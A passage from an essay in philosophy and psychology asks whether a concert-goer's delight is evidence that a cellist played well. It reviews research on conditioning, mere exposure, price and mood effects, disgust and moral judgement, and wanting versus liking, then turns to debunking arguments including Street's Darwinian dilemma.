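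The reply is ingenious, but it depends on what "because" means. Lee uses "explains" to mean that one fact guarantees another. When people say that they dislike pain because it hurts, they may mean only that the hurting causes the dislike, as a loud noise might make one baby cry but not another. If hurting merely causes dislike, a creature with a different psychology might hurt without minding, and a subjectivist could say that its pain wasn't bad. The natural view would then not support Lee on its own, and the dispute would depend on whether we can imagine severe pain that nobody minds.

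The view that pain hurts because people dislike it also supports most of what subjectivists claim, since it implies that pain is ultimately bad because of an attitude. Lee acknowledges in a footnote that it may be indeterminate whether such a view counts as realism. He is probably right that how pain feels must be part of any believable account of why it is bad, but subjectivists can accept this and still hold that pain feels that way because people dislike it. Street develops the subjectivist case further as part of her evolutionary argument against realism.

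### What follows about the cellist

If one of these theories is true and the woman's pleasure was good, it was good whether fine playing, childhood praise or a drug caused it. She therefore can't infer from its goodness how well the cellist played.

Hewitt accepts this and draws a stronger conclusion. She thinks only experiences can be good in themselves, and a performance can be good only by causing good experiences. In her view, people believe otherwise because thinking of certain things gives them pleasure, and they attribute the goodness of the pleasure to the things, much as they might attribute the green of their visual experience to the grass. This is close to Hume's picture of gilding and staining, except that Hewitt thinks the feeling really is good. If Hewitt is right, the woman is mistaken in thinking that the phrasing was good apart from any pleasure it gave.

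Sinhababu would tell her to doubt this belief without denying it, since introspection produces beliefs only about experience. Lee leaves the question open but is attracted to a mixed theory, on which experiences are objectively good or bad and other things are good because people value them. On this theory, the woman's admiration would help make the performance good, as subjectivists say, but her pleasure would be good regardless of what anyone thought of it.

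Showing that her pleasure is good for her also doesn't show that it is good as such. Lee thinks that what is bad for someone also makes the world worse, but he lets readers accept his theory for only one of these kinds of badness. Sinhababu argues that if her experience is good, anyone else's experience of exactly that kind is good too. Someone who thinks that whatever is good must be good for a particular person can agree, and add that each experience is good for whoever has it. We would need a further premise to conclude that the neighbour has a reason to care about the woman's pleasure.

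A pleasure is most clearly separate from its object when the object is terrible. Hewitt holds that a torturer's pleasure, considered purely as a feeling, is as good as the same feeling in someone who is gardening or nursing the sick. But she thinks a disposition to enjoy torture is extremely bad, because people who have it will go looking for victims. Even if the torturer's pleasure is good in some way, which many readers will find hard to accept, that does not count in favour of torture. Similarly, the delighted woman and her bored neighbour can agree that she had the better evening and still disagree about whether the cellist played well.

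## What psychology shows about how feelings of goodness are formed

The woman's brother thinks praise taught her to love the cello, and she worries that she would have loved the performance however badly the cellist had played. Nobody can test this directly. But psychologists have spent decades trying to make people like or dislike things for reasons unrelated to the things' merits, and their results give some idea of how plausible her worry is.

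An irrelevant cause might make a person enjoy a tune more than they otherwise would, or it might change only the judgement they base on that enjoyment. Researchers often can't tell which has happened from a questionnaire, because someone who rates a tune six out of seven may be reporting a feeling or stating an opinion.

Most of the experiments compare average ratings under two conditions. Researchers usually divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary from person to person, and call the result d, or g when they have adjusted it slightly for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If d is 0.5, a random member of the higher-scoring group will outscore a random member of the other group about 64% of the time. If d is 0.1, the figure is about 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

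### Liking by association

Of the effects studied in the laboratory, evaluative conditioning is the closest to the brother's story. People come to like something more because it keeps appearing with something pleasant, or less because it keeps appearing with something unpleasant. *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) pooled 214 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.52. The effect varied a lot between studies, and chance explained only about 30% of that variation. It was stronger when people knew which things had been paired.

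Psychologists have argued for years about whether pairing something with pleasant things can make people like it when they haven't noticed the pairing. The best-known evidence that it can comes from an experiment that Michael Olson and Russell Fazio published in 2001. Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021) report in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* that they repeated it on 1,478 people in 12 laboratories, with small changes that Olson and Fazio approved. Participants watched a stream of pictures and words and pressed a key whenever they saw a certain Pokémon. Another Pokémon that few of them knew appeared twenty times beside pleasant pictures and words such as "terrific", and a third appeared twenty times beside unpleasant ones. Participants then chose which Pokémon they preferred, and afterwards answered questions about what they had noticed.

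Olson and Fazio had counted people as aware only if they correctly described both pairings without much prompting. When Moran and colleagues left out the 9% who met this standard, they found a small effect among the rest (g = 0.12). When they used three broader definitions of awareness, which excluded between 28% and 49% of participants, the effect fell to between 0.03 and 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among people who counted as aware, it was between 0.24 and 0.37, depending on the definition.

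The four estimates for unaware people don't differ reliably from one another, so the experiment doesn't prove that the original effect came from people who had noticed the pairings. But it leaves very little for unaware conditioning to explain. FORRT's online record of replications, in its entry on *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, summarises a 2022 reanalysis by Kurdi and colleagues. They concluded that the measures of awareness were unreliable and that the data gave no unambiguous evidence of unaware conditioning under any definition.

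Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017), in *Subliminal influence on preferences?*, paired pictures with pleasant or unpleasant sounds and showed some of the pictures so briefly that people were unlikely to see them consciously. This avoided the problem of asking people what they had noticed. In two experiments, people's liking changed for pictures shown for a full second but not for those shown very briefly.

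The people who notice pairings are the ones whose preferences change most, so knowing about a pairing evidently doesn't prevent its effect. But the experiment may have changed some of these people's judgements without changing how much pleasure they feel. A participant who remembers that one creature kept appearing beside the word "terrific" may choose it for that reason, much as she might choose a restaurant that a friend had praised.

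Food provides clearer evidence that the pleasure itself can change. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. In 1983, Marcia Pelchat and colleagues reported that rats that had felt sick after a sweet drink later gaped at it, as if it now tasted bad. Rats that had received electric shocks after the drink also learned to avoid it, but they did not gape. The psychologist Martin Seligman described a similar change in himself. He became ill after eating steak with béarnaise sauce and could not stand the sauce for years, even after he learned that stomach flu had caused the illness.

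Conditioned liking might still fade through extinction, the process that Brandt hoped his therapy would imitate. Hofmann and colleagues found weaker effects after extinction than before. But *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning*, which reports seven experiments, found little evidence that extinction reduced likings people had acquired through their own actions and the consequences. Such likings are closer to the woman's case, in which showing enjoyment brought praise. Reversing the consequences, so that something unpleasant replaced something pleasant, did lower people's ratings in the one experiment that tried it. If the praise worked like the consequences in these experiments, the woman's love of the cello probably would not have faded just because the praise stopped.

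### Liking by repetition

She also heard the cello more often than most children do, and repetition may be enough to make someone like something. In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed students nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, some of them 25 times and others only once or twice. The more often they had seen a word or character, the more likely they were to guess that it meant something good, and the more often they had seen a man's face, the more they thought they would like him. Zajonc called this the mere exposure effect.

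Robert Zajonc and William Kunst-Wilson flashed irregular octagons on a screen for a thousandth of a second each. When participants then saw each shape next to a new one, they could not tell which they had seen before, but they preferred the old shape about 60% of the time. Unlike evaluative conditioning, then, mere exposure seems to work on people who don't know they have been exposed to anything.

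A meta-analysis published in 2017 combined 268 curves, taken from 81 articles, that showed how people's responses changed with the number of exposures. Liking rose at first and then fell for things people saw, but this pattern did not appear for things they heard. The research therefore gives less support than one might expect to the idea that someone loves the cello because she heard it so often.

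Psychologists disagree about why exposure has this effect. One explanation is that familiar things are easier to take in, and that this ease is itself pleasant. Another is that people mistake the ease for liking, in which case the effect should shrink once they know its source. Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino, who favoured the second explanation, reported in 1994 that people rated pictures less favourably when they believed they had seen them before, as if they were discounting the ease.

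These findings concern shapes and words that have hardly any merits to notice, but James Cutting studied paintings. People usually prefer the Impressionist paintings that appear most often in books, and Cutting wondered whether this is because they have seen them more. During a psychology course at Cornell University, he showed students little-known Impressionist works more often than famous ones, for a couple of seconds each and without comment. By the end of the course, the students no longer preferred the famous paintings.

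Cutting's result seems to count against the idea that great paintings become famous because people can see how good they are, but his obscure paintings were mostly good too. Aaron Meskin and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure at the University of Leeds with work by the American painter Thomas Kinkade, whose glowing cottages critics generally despise. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), they reported that students liked Kinkade's paintings less the more often they saw them, but found no such decline for paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais. The study was small and tested only one bad painter, and the students may already have disliked his kind of painting. Even so, it suggests that the effect of repetition on a feeling can depend partly on the quality of the object, as Hume supposed when he relied on the test of time.

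### The price of the wine

People may enjoy something more when they believe it is expensive. Hilke Plassmann and colleagues tested this with wine in 2008. Twenty people lay in a brain scanner and sipped what they believed were five different Cabernet Sauvignons, identified only by price. There were actually three wines, one presented as both a $5 and a $45 bottle and another as both a $10 and a $90 bottle. Participants rated each of these two wines as more pleasant when they believed it cost more. When they tasted the wines again some weeks later, without prices, the difference disappeared.

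The scans were meant to test whether people enjoyed the wine more at the higher price or only said they did. The higher price increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead whose activity tends to rise with reported pleasantness. The areas that first process taste showed no such difference. This suggests that the price changed how much people enjoyed the wine but not its flavour. The inference is indirect, because activity in that region doesn't always mean pleasure, but wanting to look discerning would not obviously produce it.

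The effect has held up fairly well. Liane Schmidt, Plassmann and others replicated it in 2017 by giving 30 people a single €12 wine labelled at €3, €6 or €18. Outside the scanner, Christoph Werner and colleagues (2021) poured wine for 140 visitors to a public event in Basel. Quadrupling the stated price of a cheap wine made it more pleasant to them, but cutting the stated price of an expensive wine didn't make it less pleasant. The price also seems to add a lot of enjoyment that the wine itself doesn't. Robin Goldstein and colleagues (2008) examined more than 6,000 blind tastings and found that people without wine training enjoyed expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones.

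Leonard Lee, Shane Frederick and Dan Ariely (2006) tested whether expectations change the pleasure of a taste or only people's judgement of it. They offered drinkers in pubs a choice between an ordinary beer and the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. Of those who knew nothing about the vinegar, 59% preferred the beer that contained it. Only 30% did if they learned about the vinegar before tasting, but 52% did if they learned about it after tasting and before choosing. If knowing about the vinegar had only affected people's opinion of vinegar in beer, it should have mattered just as much after tasting. Learning about it beforehand seems instead to have made the beer taste worse. This is a single set of pub experiments, but it suggests that expectations affect the pleasure itself and that correcting them later may not undo the effect.

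### Rain and life satisfaction

The evidence about mood was once among the most admired in social psychology. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall that Norbert Schwarz became interested in mood because his life looked better on some days than on others, even though nothing important had changed. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), he and Gerald Clore asked 61 students to describe a recent happy or sad event vividly and then say how satisfied they were with their lives. They also interviewed 84 people by telephone on sunny or rainy days. In both experiments, people in a better mood said they were more satisfied with their lives.

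When Schwarz and Clore led people in a bad mood to blame it on something irrelevant, such as the weather, the mood no longer lowered their satisfaction with their lives. They presumably still felt gloomy, but they no longer treated the gloom as information about their lives. People in a good mood did not make the same correction. Schwarz and Clore suggested that unpleasant feelings prompt people to look for an explanation and pleasant ones do not. If so, pleasant feelings may be harder to check than unpleasant ones.

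Later researchers have struggled to reproduce even the basic effect. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, notes that the gap between sunny and rainy days in the original study was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, or about one standard deviation. By comparison, other research found a difference in life satisfaction of about 1.5 points between people who had just married and people who had just lost a spouse. In a survey of Australian households with 90,000 observations, weather made almost no difference to life satisfaction. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no effect of weather among a million Americans, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

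Schwarz replied that his experiment was about misattributing moods, not about weather, and that the surveys did not measure mood. This is a fair point, and Simonsohn agrees that the surveys don't refute the theory. In 2017, Stevie Yap and colleagues tested the idea more directly in nine experiments, each with 118 to 401 participants. Some closely copied earlier studies, and others tested the same idea in different ways. Most showed no significant effect of mood on judgements of happiness or life satisfaction, and the effects they did find were much smaller than the original ones. Schwarz and Clore remembered the 1983 studies going so smoothly that they wondered whether they had forgotten the complications or were "just plain lucky".

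Mood could still matter more to a narrower judgement, such as whether a cellist is good. A listener may have only an hour's evidence about the cellist, whereas she has years of evidence about her own life to weigh against her mood on one wet afternoon. But these experiments no longer strongly support the idea that passing moods regularly distort what people think is good.

### Disgust and moral judgement

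In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust whenever they read the word "take" or, for others, the word "often", without remembering why. The participants then judged short stories about misconduct, and they tended to judge more harshly when a story contained their word. In another story, a student named Dan organised discussions and tried to choose topics that would interest both professors and students. Dan had done nothing wrong, but some participants whose word was in the story condemned him, and one explained that he seemed to be "up to something". On average, though, participants rated Dan's behaviour near the bottom of the scale of wrongness.

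Other psychologists produced disgust with bad smells, dirty desks and unpleasant drinks. Jesse Prinz, who explains right and wrong in terms of our sentiments, worked on one of these experiments with Kendall Eskine and Natalie Kacinik in 2011. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, and asked them to judge six acts, including shoplifting and eating one's dead dog. Those given the bitter drink judged the acts much more harshly than those given water (d = 1.09) or punch (d = 1.22).

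In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues report eleven attempts to repeat this experiment, with 1,137 participants in all. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of wrongness was 70.65 after the bitter drink, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after sweet punch. The people who drank punch were, if anything, slightly harsher than those who had the bitter drink. One analysis did find a reliable difference between the bitter drink and water, but disgust can hardly explain it if the punch had the same effect.

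Participants rated the drink's disgustingness at 5.84 out of 7, compared with 1.36 for water. They felt disgust while they were judging, but it made almost no difference to their judgments. Perhaps this was because they knew where the disgust came from, whereas Wheatley and Haidt's participants did not. That would fit the theory that people use a feeling as information only until they find another explanation for it. But Eskine's participants also knew what they had drunk, and they still gave much harsher verdicts.

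The wider literature is less consistent. In *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* (2015), Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found that incidental disgust had a small average effect on moral judgment, d = 0.11, which was largest for tastes and smells. When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect fell to −0.01. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini report a much higher figure of 0.40, based on 101 studies, in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025).

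Nearly half of those 101 studies only measured correlations, often between how severely people make moral judgements and how easily they are disgusted in general. For disgust felt at the time of the study, Salvo and colleagues report an effect of 0.30. Their checks found little sign of publication bias, but they included only peer-reviewed work, and their list of studies contains Eskine's original experiment without the eleven replications. When the disgust was not directed at anyone and the moral judgement concerned other people, the effect was about zero. The replications deserve more weight because the laboratories committed to their methods beforehand and the pooled result includes every laboratory's data, regardless of the outcome. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) reports three large replications testing a separate claim, that disgust makes people behave unethically,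 and they also found no effect.

There is better evidence that people's moral views are connected to their general sensitivity to disgust. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 between the two in data from more than 72,000 people. But disgust may shape moral views, moral views may shape disgust, or a strict upbringing may produce both. The correlation doesn't show that a foul drink can make an innocent act seem wrong.

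### Wanting without liking

In all these experiments, researchers treat a preference as a sign of pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent much of his career showing that one can occur without the other. He calls the pull that makes an animal pursue a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of getting it "liking", and he thinks different brain systems produce them.

In 1989 Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the brains of rats. At the time, many scientists thought this chemical messenger was the source of pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did, and they still gaped at bitter tastes. They seemed to like sugar without wanting it. In a later experiment, mice with unusually high dopamine ran faster towards a sweet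 reward but showed no more signs of enjoying it than normal mice. Injecting opioids into certain tiny regions of the brain, however, can increase the lip-licking.

Mike Robinson and Berridge found an especially clear case in 2013. They trained rats to expect a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea whenever a certain metal lever appeared. The rats hated the water and kept away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over to sniff and nibble it, even though they had not yet tasted salt in this new state and the salty water had only ever disgusted them.

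Berridge and Terry Robinson explain addiction in a similar way. They think drugs make the wanting system oversensitive, so that an addict craves a drug more and more even though he enjoys it no more than before, and perhaps less. His craving doesn't fade when he learns what is causing it. A rat's facial reaction is not a report of conscious pleasure, and Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means only the reaction. But the separation between wanting and liking would help explain the man who finishes a bag of stale crisps he doesn't enjoy, and possibly Johnston's man with the urge to turn doorknobs.

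Music may be a partial exception. Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave 27 people a drug that raises dopamine activity, a drug that blocks it and a placebo, on separate days, and played them songs each time. The first drug increased the pleasure they took in the music and the money they would spend on it, and the second reduced both. Dopamine may therefore contribute to some human pleasures, particularly ones that depend on anticipating what comes next. Still, the woman's buying a ticket for the following night is only indirect evidence that she enjoyed the first concert.

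### Sour grapes

People may also come to dislike what they can't have. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster took this as his model of an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox's view changes because the grapes are out of reach, and he is unaware of the change. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what is available, as the Stoics advised. He also distinguished it from learning. Someone who has tried city life and learned to prefer it will probably still prefer it when she is free to leave, whereas a fox who was consoling himself should change his mind if the grapes come within reach.

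Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum conclude that contentment is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going, because people can adapt to deprivation. Sen cites a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and, as far as she could tell, were not angry about it until a government programme encouraged them to think their situation could change.

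Their examples are persuasive but hard to interpret. A widow who said she was well may have grown used to pain, thought that only serious disease counted as illness, or learned that complaining did her no good. In the last two cases she would suffer as much as ever, and only her judgement of her health or her willingness to complain would have adapted.

Some experiments suggest that people adjust their preferences to their options. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances and then let them choose one of two as a gift. Afterwards, they rated the chosen appliance higher and the rejected one lower. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this could happen even if nobody's preferences changed. First ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals a little more about what a person liked all along, so later ratings will tend to agree with it. Researchers then designed versions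 that avoid this problem. Maya Enisman and colleagues (2021) pooled 43 such studies and still found an effect of about d = 0.40, so choosing does seem to change what people like.

Hallgeir Sjåstad and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment closer to the fable of the sour grapes. They randomly told people that they had done well or badly on a test, then asked how happy a top score in the next round would make them. Those told they had done badly predicted less happiness. But when the experimenters then gave people top scores, those same people were happier than they had predicted, so disappointment had lowered their opinion of success without making it less enjoyable.

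Hardship on a larger scale doesn't always produce contentment either. Andrew Clark and colleagues followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012 and found that those who fell into poverty became less satisfied with their lives and stayed less satisfied for as long as they were poor. Germans who become poor can remember a better life and see people around them living one, which Sen's widows perhaps could not. Adaptation may be strongest in people who have never known an alternative, who are also the hardest to test.

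### How large the influences are

The most dramatic results in this literature mostly came from small experiments, and they have shrunk the most. A bitter drink had an effect of more than one standard deviation in the original experiment, but almost none in a sample twenty times as large. The effect of rain on life satisfaction also shrank to almost nothing in a larger sample. Moran and colleagues calculate that if the true effect of unaware conditioning is 0.12, the original experiment had only a 13% chance of detecting it. When experiments are that unlikely to detect an effect, those that do are likely to overestimate it, because only an unusually large result will count as significant.

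The evidence is stronger for the effects of noticed pairings, repeated exposure to pictures, and price, though these effects are mostly modest. If we treat Hofmann's average of 0.52 as a difference between two groups of equal size, the pairings account for about 6% of the variation in how much people like things. Some of the other 94% may be a response to merit, but a good deal may come from other causes that have as little to do with merit as the pairings did. These causes could have a large effect together even if each has a small effect separately.

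Laboratory effects may also be a poor guide to the effects of a childhood. Psychologists choose bland, unfamiliar objects so that nothing else will interfere, which probably makes people easier to influence, but they spend only minutes influencing them, while the woman's family had years. Josh McDermott and colleagues (2016) studied the effects of lifelong experience by playing chords to the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon, some of whom had heard very little Western music. Most Western listeners find consonant chords, such as a major triad, much more pleasant than dissonant ones. The Tsimane' could hear the difference but found them equally pleasant.

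If even the pleasantness of a major chord depends on what a listener grew up hearing, the brother is probably right that the woman's upbringing had a lot to do with her love of the cello. But McDermott's listeners differed in their taste for a whole class of sounds. None of these experiments tested anything like the further claim that her upbringing left her unable to tell a fine performance from a poor one.

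## When knowing a feeling's causes removes its weight as evidence

Suppose the woman's brother is right that childhood praise taught her to love the cello. Every feeling has causes, so this alone can't discredit hers. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out what else a critic would have to show. A debunking argument says that a belief or feeling deserves no trust because its causes have no connection with the truth. Kahane gives such arguments two premises and a conclusion:

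1. Some process explains why a person believes something.
2. That process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
3. Therefore the person's belief is unjustified.

The simplest example is someone who tosses a coin to decide what to believe. Once she remembers the toss, she should give up the belief, although it may happen to be true. In the same way, a debunking argument supplies an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Such arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. The bored neighbour, for example, may dislike the cello because his parents made him practise it every evening.

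For the argument to work, the first premise has to mean that the off-track process leaves no room for one that tracks the truth. Kahane mentions a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, the disease might only have drawn his attention to something he had good reason to believe, or it might have led him to look for good reasons, which then sustained the belief. So the brother has to say that praise explains his sister's delight so completely that the quality of the playing made no difference, which is a stronger claim than that praise made her a lover of the cello.

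Kahane thinks a feeling's causes matter most when the person can give no further reasons for it. The woman can defend her admiration by pointing to the bars where the cellist held back, and her brother then has to answer that defence. But if someone asks why holding back was a merit there, she may be able to say only that it strikes her as one. If praise alone explains why it does, she has no further defence of her admiration.

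### Feelings as targets

Kahane's argument concerns beliefs, but Schechter extends the idea to emotions, desires and preferences in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*. He says information debunks a mental state when it makes the state less rational to have. For example, a man might learn that he is furious with a friend because the friend's behaviour resonates with something from his early childhood, or that he prefers jazz to pop because he wanted to be different as a teenager. Schechter reports that people resist the jazz example more than any of his others. Perhaps this is because someone can like jazz without claiming it is better than pop.

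Schechter thinks some mental states can't be debunked. A headache is neither rational nor irrational, so nothing about its causes could make it less rational. He says the same, with some qualification, of perceptual experiences. A man who learns he has swallowed a hallucinogen is no less rational for seeing snakes on the carpet, though he would be less rational if he believed they were there.

The shiver down the woman's back is like the headache. Her admiration could be debunked if admiration can fit or fail to fit its object. If admiration is instead a kind of perception, it is like the vision of snakes, and the brother's story could undermine only the belief she bases on it. In either case, if the story is true and complete, it casts doubt on her belief that the performance was good.

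### The calculation

We can use the likelihood ratio to work out how much trouble. As before, V is the claim that the performance is good and F is the woman's delight. Suppose that she starts with even odds, that good playing delights her nine times out of ten, and that poor playing delights her three times out of ten. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(V|F) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

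Now suppose that her training has made her 0.9 likely to be delighted by any cello playing, good or bad:

P(V|F) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5

She is back where she started, however intense her delight.

If her training has raised P(F|not-V) only to 0.6, the result is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6, so her delight is still weak evidence. She should reach the same result if she is only half convinced of her brother's complete debunking, on which poor playing would delight her as often as good playing. If she thinks that his claim and her original estimate are equally likely to be correct, P(F|not-V) is halfway between 0.9 and 0.3, which is again 0.6.

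Her training might also have made her a better judge. Suppose the adults were fine musicians who praised her for enjoying good playing and, whenever she enjoyed a clumsy recording, played her a better one. After ten years of this, good playing might still delight her nine times in ten, and poor playing only one time in ten. Her delight should then raise her confidence that the playing is good from 0.5 to 0.9. Praise would explain her feelings as fully as it does in her brother's version, but her feelings would track the quality of the playing because the adults' praise depended on it. Her brother remembers them praising her whenever she enjoyed the cello, but he may not have noticed what they did when she enjoyed something bad.

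### "I would have felt differently"

The woman might also be troubled that she would have been bored if she had grown up in another family. The philosopher G. A. Cohen explored a worry of this kind in *Paradoxes of Conviction*. In 1961 he chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting. At Oxford he came to believe in the distinction between analytic truths, true just because of what the words mean, and synthetic truths, whose truth depends on something more. Philosophers of his generation who went to Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction, mostly rejected it. Cohen studied Quine's arguments carefully and decided they were bad. But he couldn't believe that the students at each university had reached their teachers' conclusions by coincidence, and having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

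Cohen turned this into an argument that many inherited beliefs are irrational. He held that you lack good reason to believe something if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than other people's grounds for a rival belief. People who believe what their upbringing taught them can often see that they are in this position. A devout Presbyterian may realise that she would have been a devout Catholic if she had grown up in her twin sister's home, and that Catholics' grounds are no worse than hers. Cohen found his conclusion hard to accept and was not sure the argument was sound. Boot, in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, argues that it is fallacious.

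The argument was not meant to cover everything people learn as children. Someone who learned that the earth is round can admit that flat-earthers would have taught her otherwise and still hold her belief, because she can point to overwhelming grounds for it. Matters of taste are harder. Brian Barry gave Cohen the example of two people who see the same play and agree about its merits and faults, but disagree about how good it is because different features impress them. Barry saw nothing irrational in this. Cohen replied that each can comfortably keep her opinion if she thinks her own judgement or sensibility is better, but he thought it would be peculiar for them to go on disagreeing if they both attributed the difference to their backgrounds.

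*You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with an example in which the cause of a belief also supports it. White believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. Schechter cites White among those who question whether learning about a belief's origins ever undermines it in a way that doesn't reduce to some other issue.

Disagreement seems to be the other issue in Cohen's case. If he had learned only that equally able philosophers at Harvard rejected the distinction, he would have had much the same reason for doubt, even without knowing how either group formed its views. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) makes the verdict depend on the quality of the reasons on each side. If the Harvard reasons are just as strong when considered impartially, and each side simply knows its own reasons better, Cohen should doubt his belief.

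The same thing can happen at the concert. Suppose the woman's twin, who grew up elsewhere, is just as good a judge and is three times as likely to be bored by poor playing as by good playing. If this performance bores her, her boredom cancels the woman's delight in the original calculation, provided that their reactions are connected only through the quality of the playing. Anyone who knows about both reactions should return to even odds that the playing is good. Both sisters' feelings track the quality of the playing fairly well, but here they conflict.

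Cohen also thought that a plausible story about a merely hypothetical twin should be just as challenging, which seems too strong. When the concert-goer imagines growing up in another family, she changes the listener and keeps the playing the same. But the likelihood ratio depends on how the same listener would respond to different playing. A woman from Lisbon would probably not have learned Portuguese if she had grown up in Helsinki, but she can still tell a Portuguese sentence from a garbled one. An imaginary bored twin should worry the concert-goer only if she has reason to think the twin's ear would have been about as good as her own.

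### Street's Darwinian dilemma

If good musicians trained the woman, they must have had teachers too, and so must their teachers. A value realist will want this chain to have been connected at some point with what is really good. Street argues that realists can't explain that connection. On her constructivist alternative, what is good depends on people's own attitudes.

Street starts by claiming that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach would have run off cliffs, and those that saw kinship as a reason to attack would have killed their young. So it is not surprising that people in most times and places think they have reason to survive, to put their own children first and to return favours.

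Street thinks natural selection mainly shaped basic tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, and that these tendencies then influenced people's judgements. She doesn't think genes fix anyone's considered opinions. On this view, if human beings had evolved more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's children, and women might not hold it against them. She offers the evolutionary details as speculation and asks what would follow if they were roughly right.

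A realist has to say how this influence relates to independent truths about value. If she says they are unrelated, then selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You might get there, but only by luck. A vast number of other sets of values were possible, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if ours turned out to be mostly true.

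The realist could reply that people reflect on their values and correct them. Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But people can assess some of their value judgements only by relying on other value judgements. If natural selection contaminated all of them, it contaminated the ones people use to make corrections.

If the realist instead says that there is a relation, Street thinks it would have to be that selection favoured ancestors who could detect truths about value. Derek Parfit suggested to her that selection might have favoured an ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured long necks in giraffes. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. She thinks it is a worse explanation than the adaptive link account, on which value judgements connect situations with useful responses, roughly as a reflex pulls a hand away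 from a hot surface. For example, judging that you should help people who have helped you makes you more likely to help them. On this account, ancestors who made that judgement tended to have more descendants, whether or not it was true.

Street gives three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account. It is simpler, because it doesn't need independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because it is easy to see why parents who care for their children leave more descendants, but hard to see how detecting an independent truth that they ought to care for them would help. And it explains more, including the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse. Many people now think this tendency is mistaken, so they can't explain it as the detection of a truth.

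The realist must therefore accept either a poor scientific hypothesis or the conclusion that most of our value judgements are probably false. Street concludes that we should give up realism, because if what is valuable ultimately depends on our attitudes, there is no coincidence to explain. Richard Joyce uses similar evolutionary premises but keeps a realist account of what moral claims mean. He concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified, though he thinks we may have practical reasons to keep them as a fiction.

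Musical taste has no obvious survival value, so a realist might say that the ability to detect beauty is a by-product of some other ability, as our capacity for astrophysics presumably is. Street answers that detecting independent truths about value would take a specialised and complicated capacity, and that such capacities rarely arise by accident. Nobody thinks, for example, that the human eye in its present form is a side effect of something else. Kahane adds that a trait that spread by chance or evolved for another purpose would be even more like the result of a coin toss.

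Street thinks the dilemma would work with any sufficiently widespread cause of our values, as long as science could explain the cause's effects better without mentioning value. Upbringing could be such a cause. The brother's story is a small version of her argument, with praise in place of natural selection.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Kahane thinks Street's argument has considerable force, but he doubts that evolution can straightforwardly explain all our values, since they vary so much between cultures. If evolution explains some values much better than others, the argument should reduce our justification proportionally rather than lead to total scepticism.

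This doesn't let a realist simply keep whatever evolution seems not to explain. Peter Singer trusts impartial concern for everyone because selection would have favoured concern for relatives and allies instead. Kahane replies by imagining a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic tells him that his backyard is nothing special, so he should count every blade in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting it impartially is pointless too. Likewise, if selection discredits our concern for people close to us, it is hard to see how extending that concern to strangers would make it more credible.

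Johnston observed that everyday debunking is always partial. He adds that we look for a special explanation when an appearance of value is illusory because we assume that appearances of value aren't always illusory. Street's argument removes that assumption.

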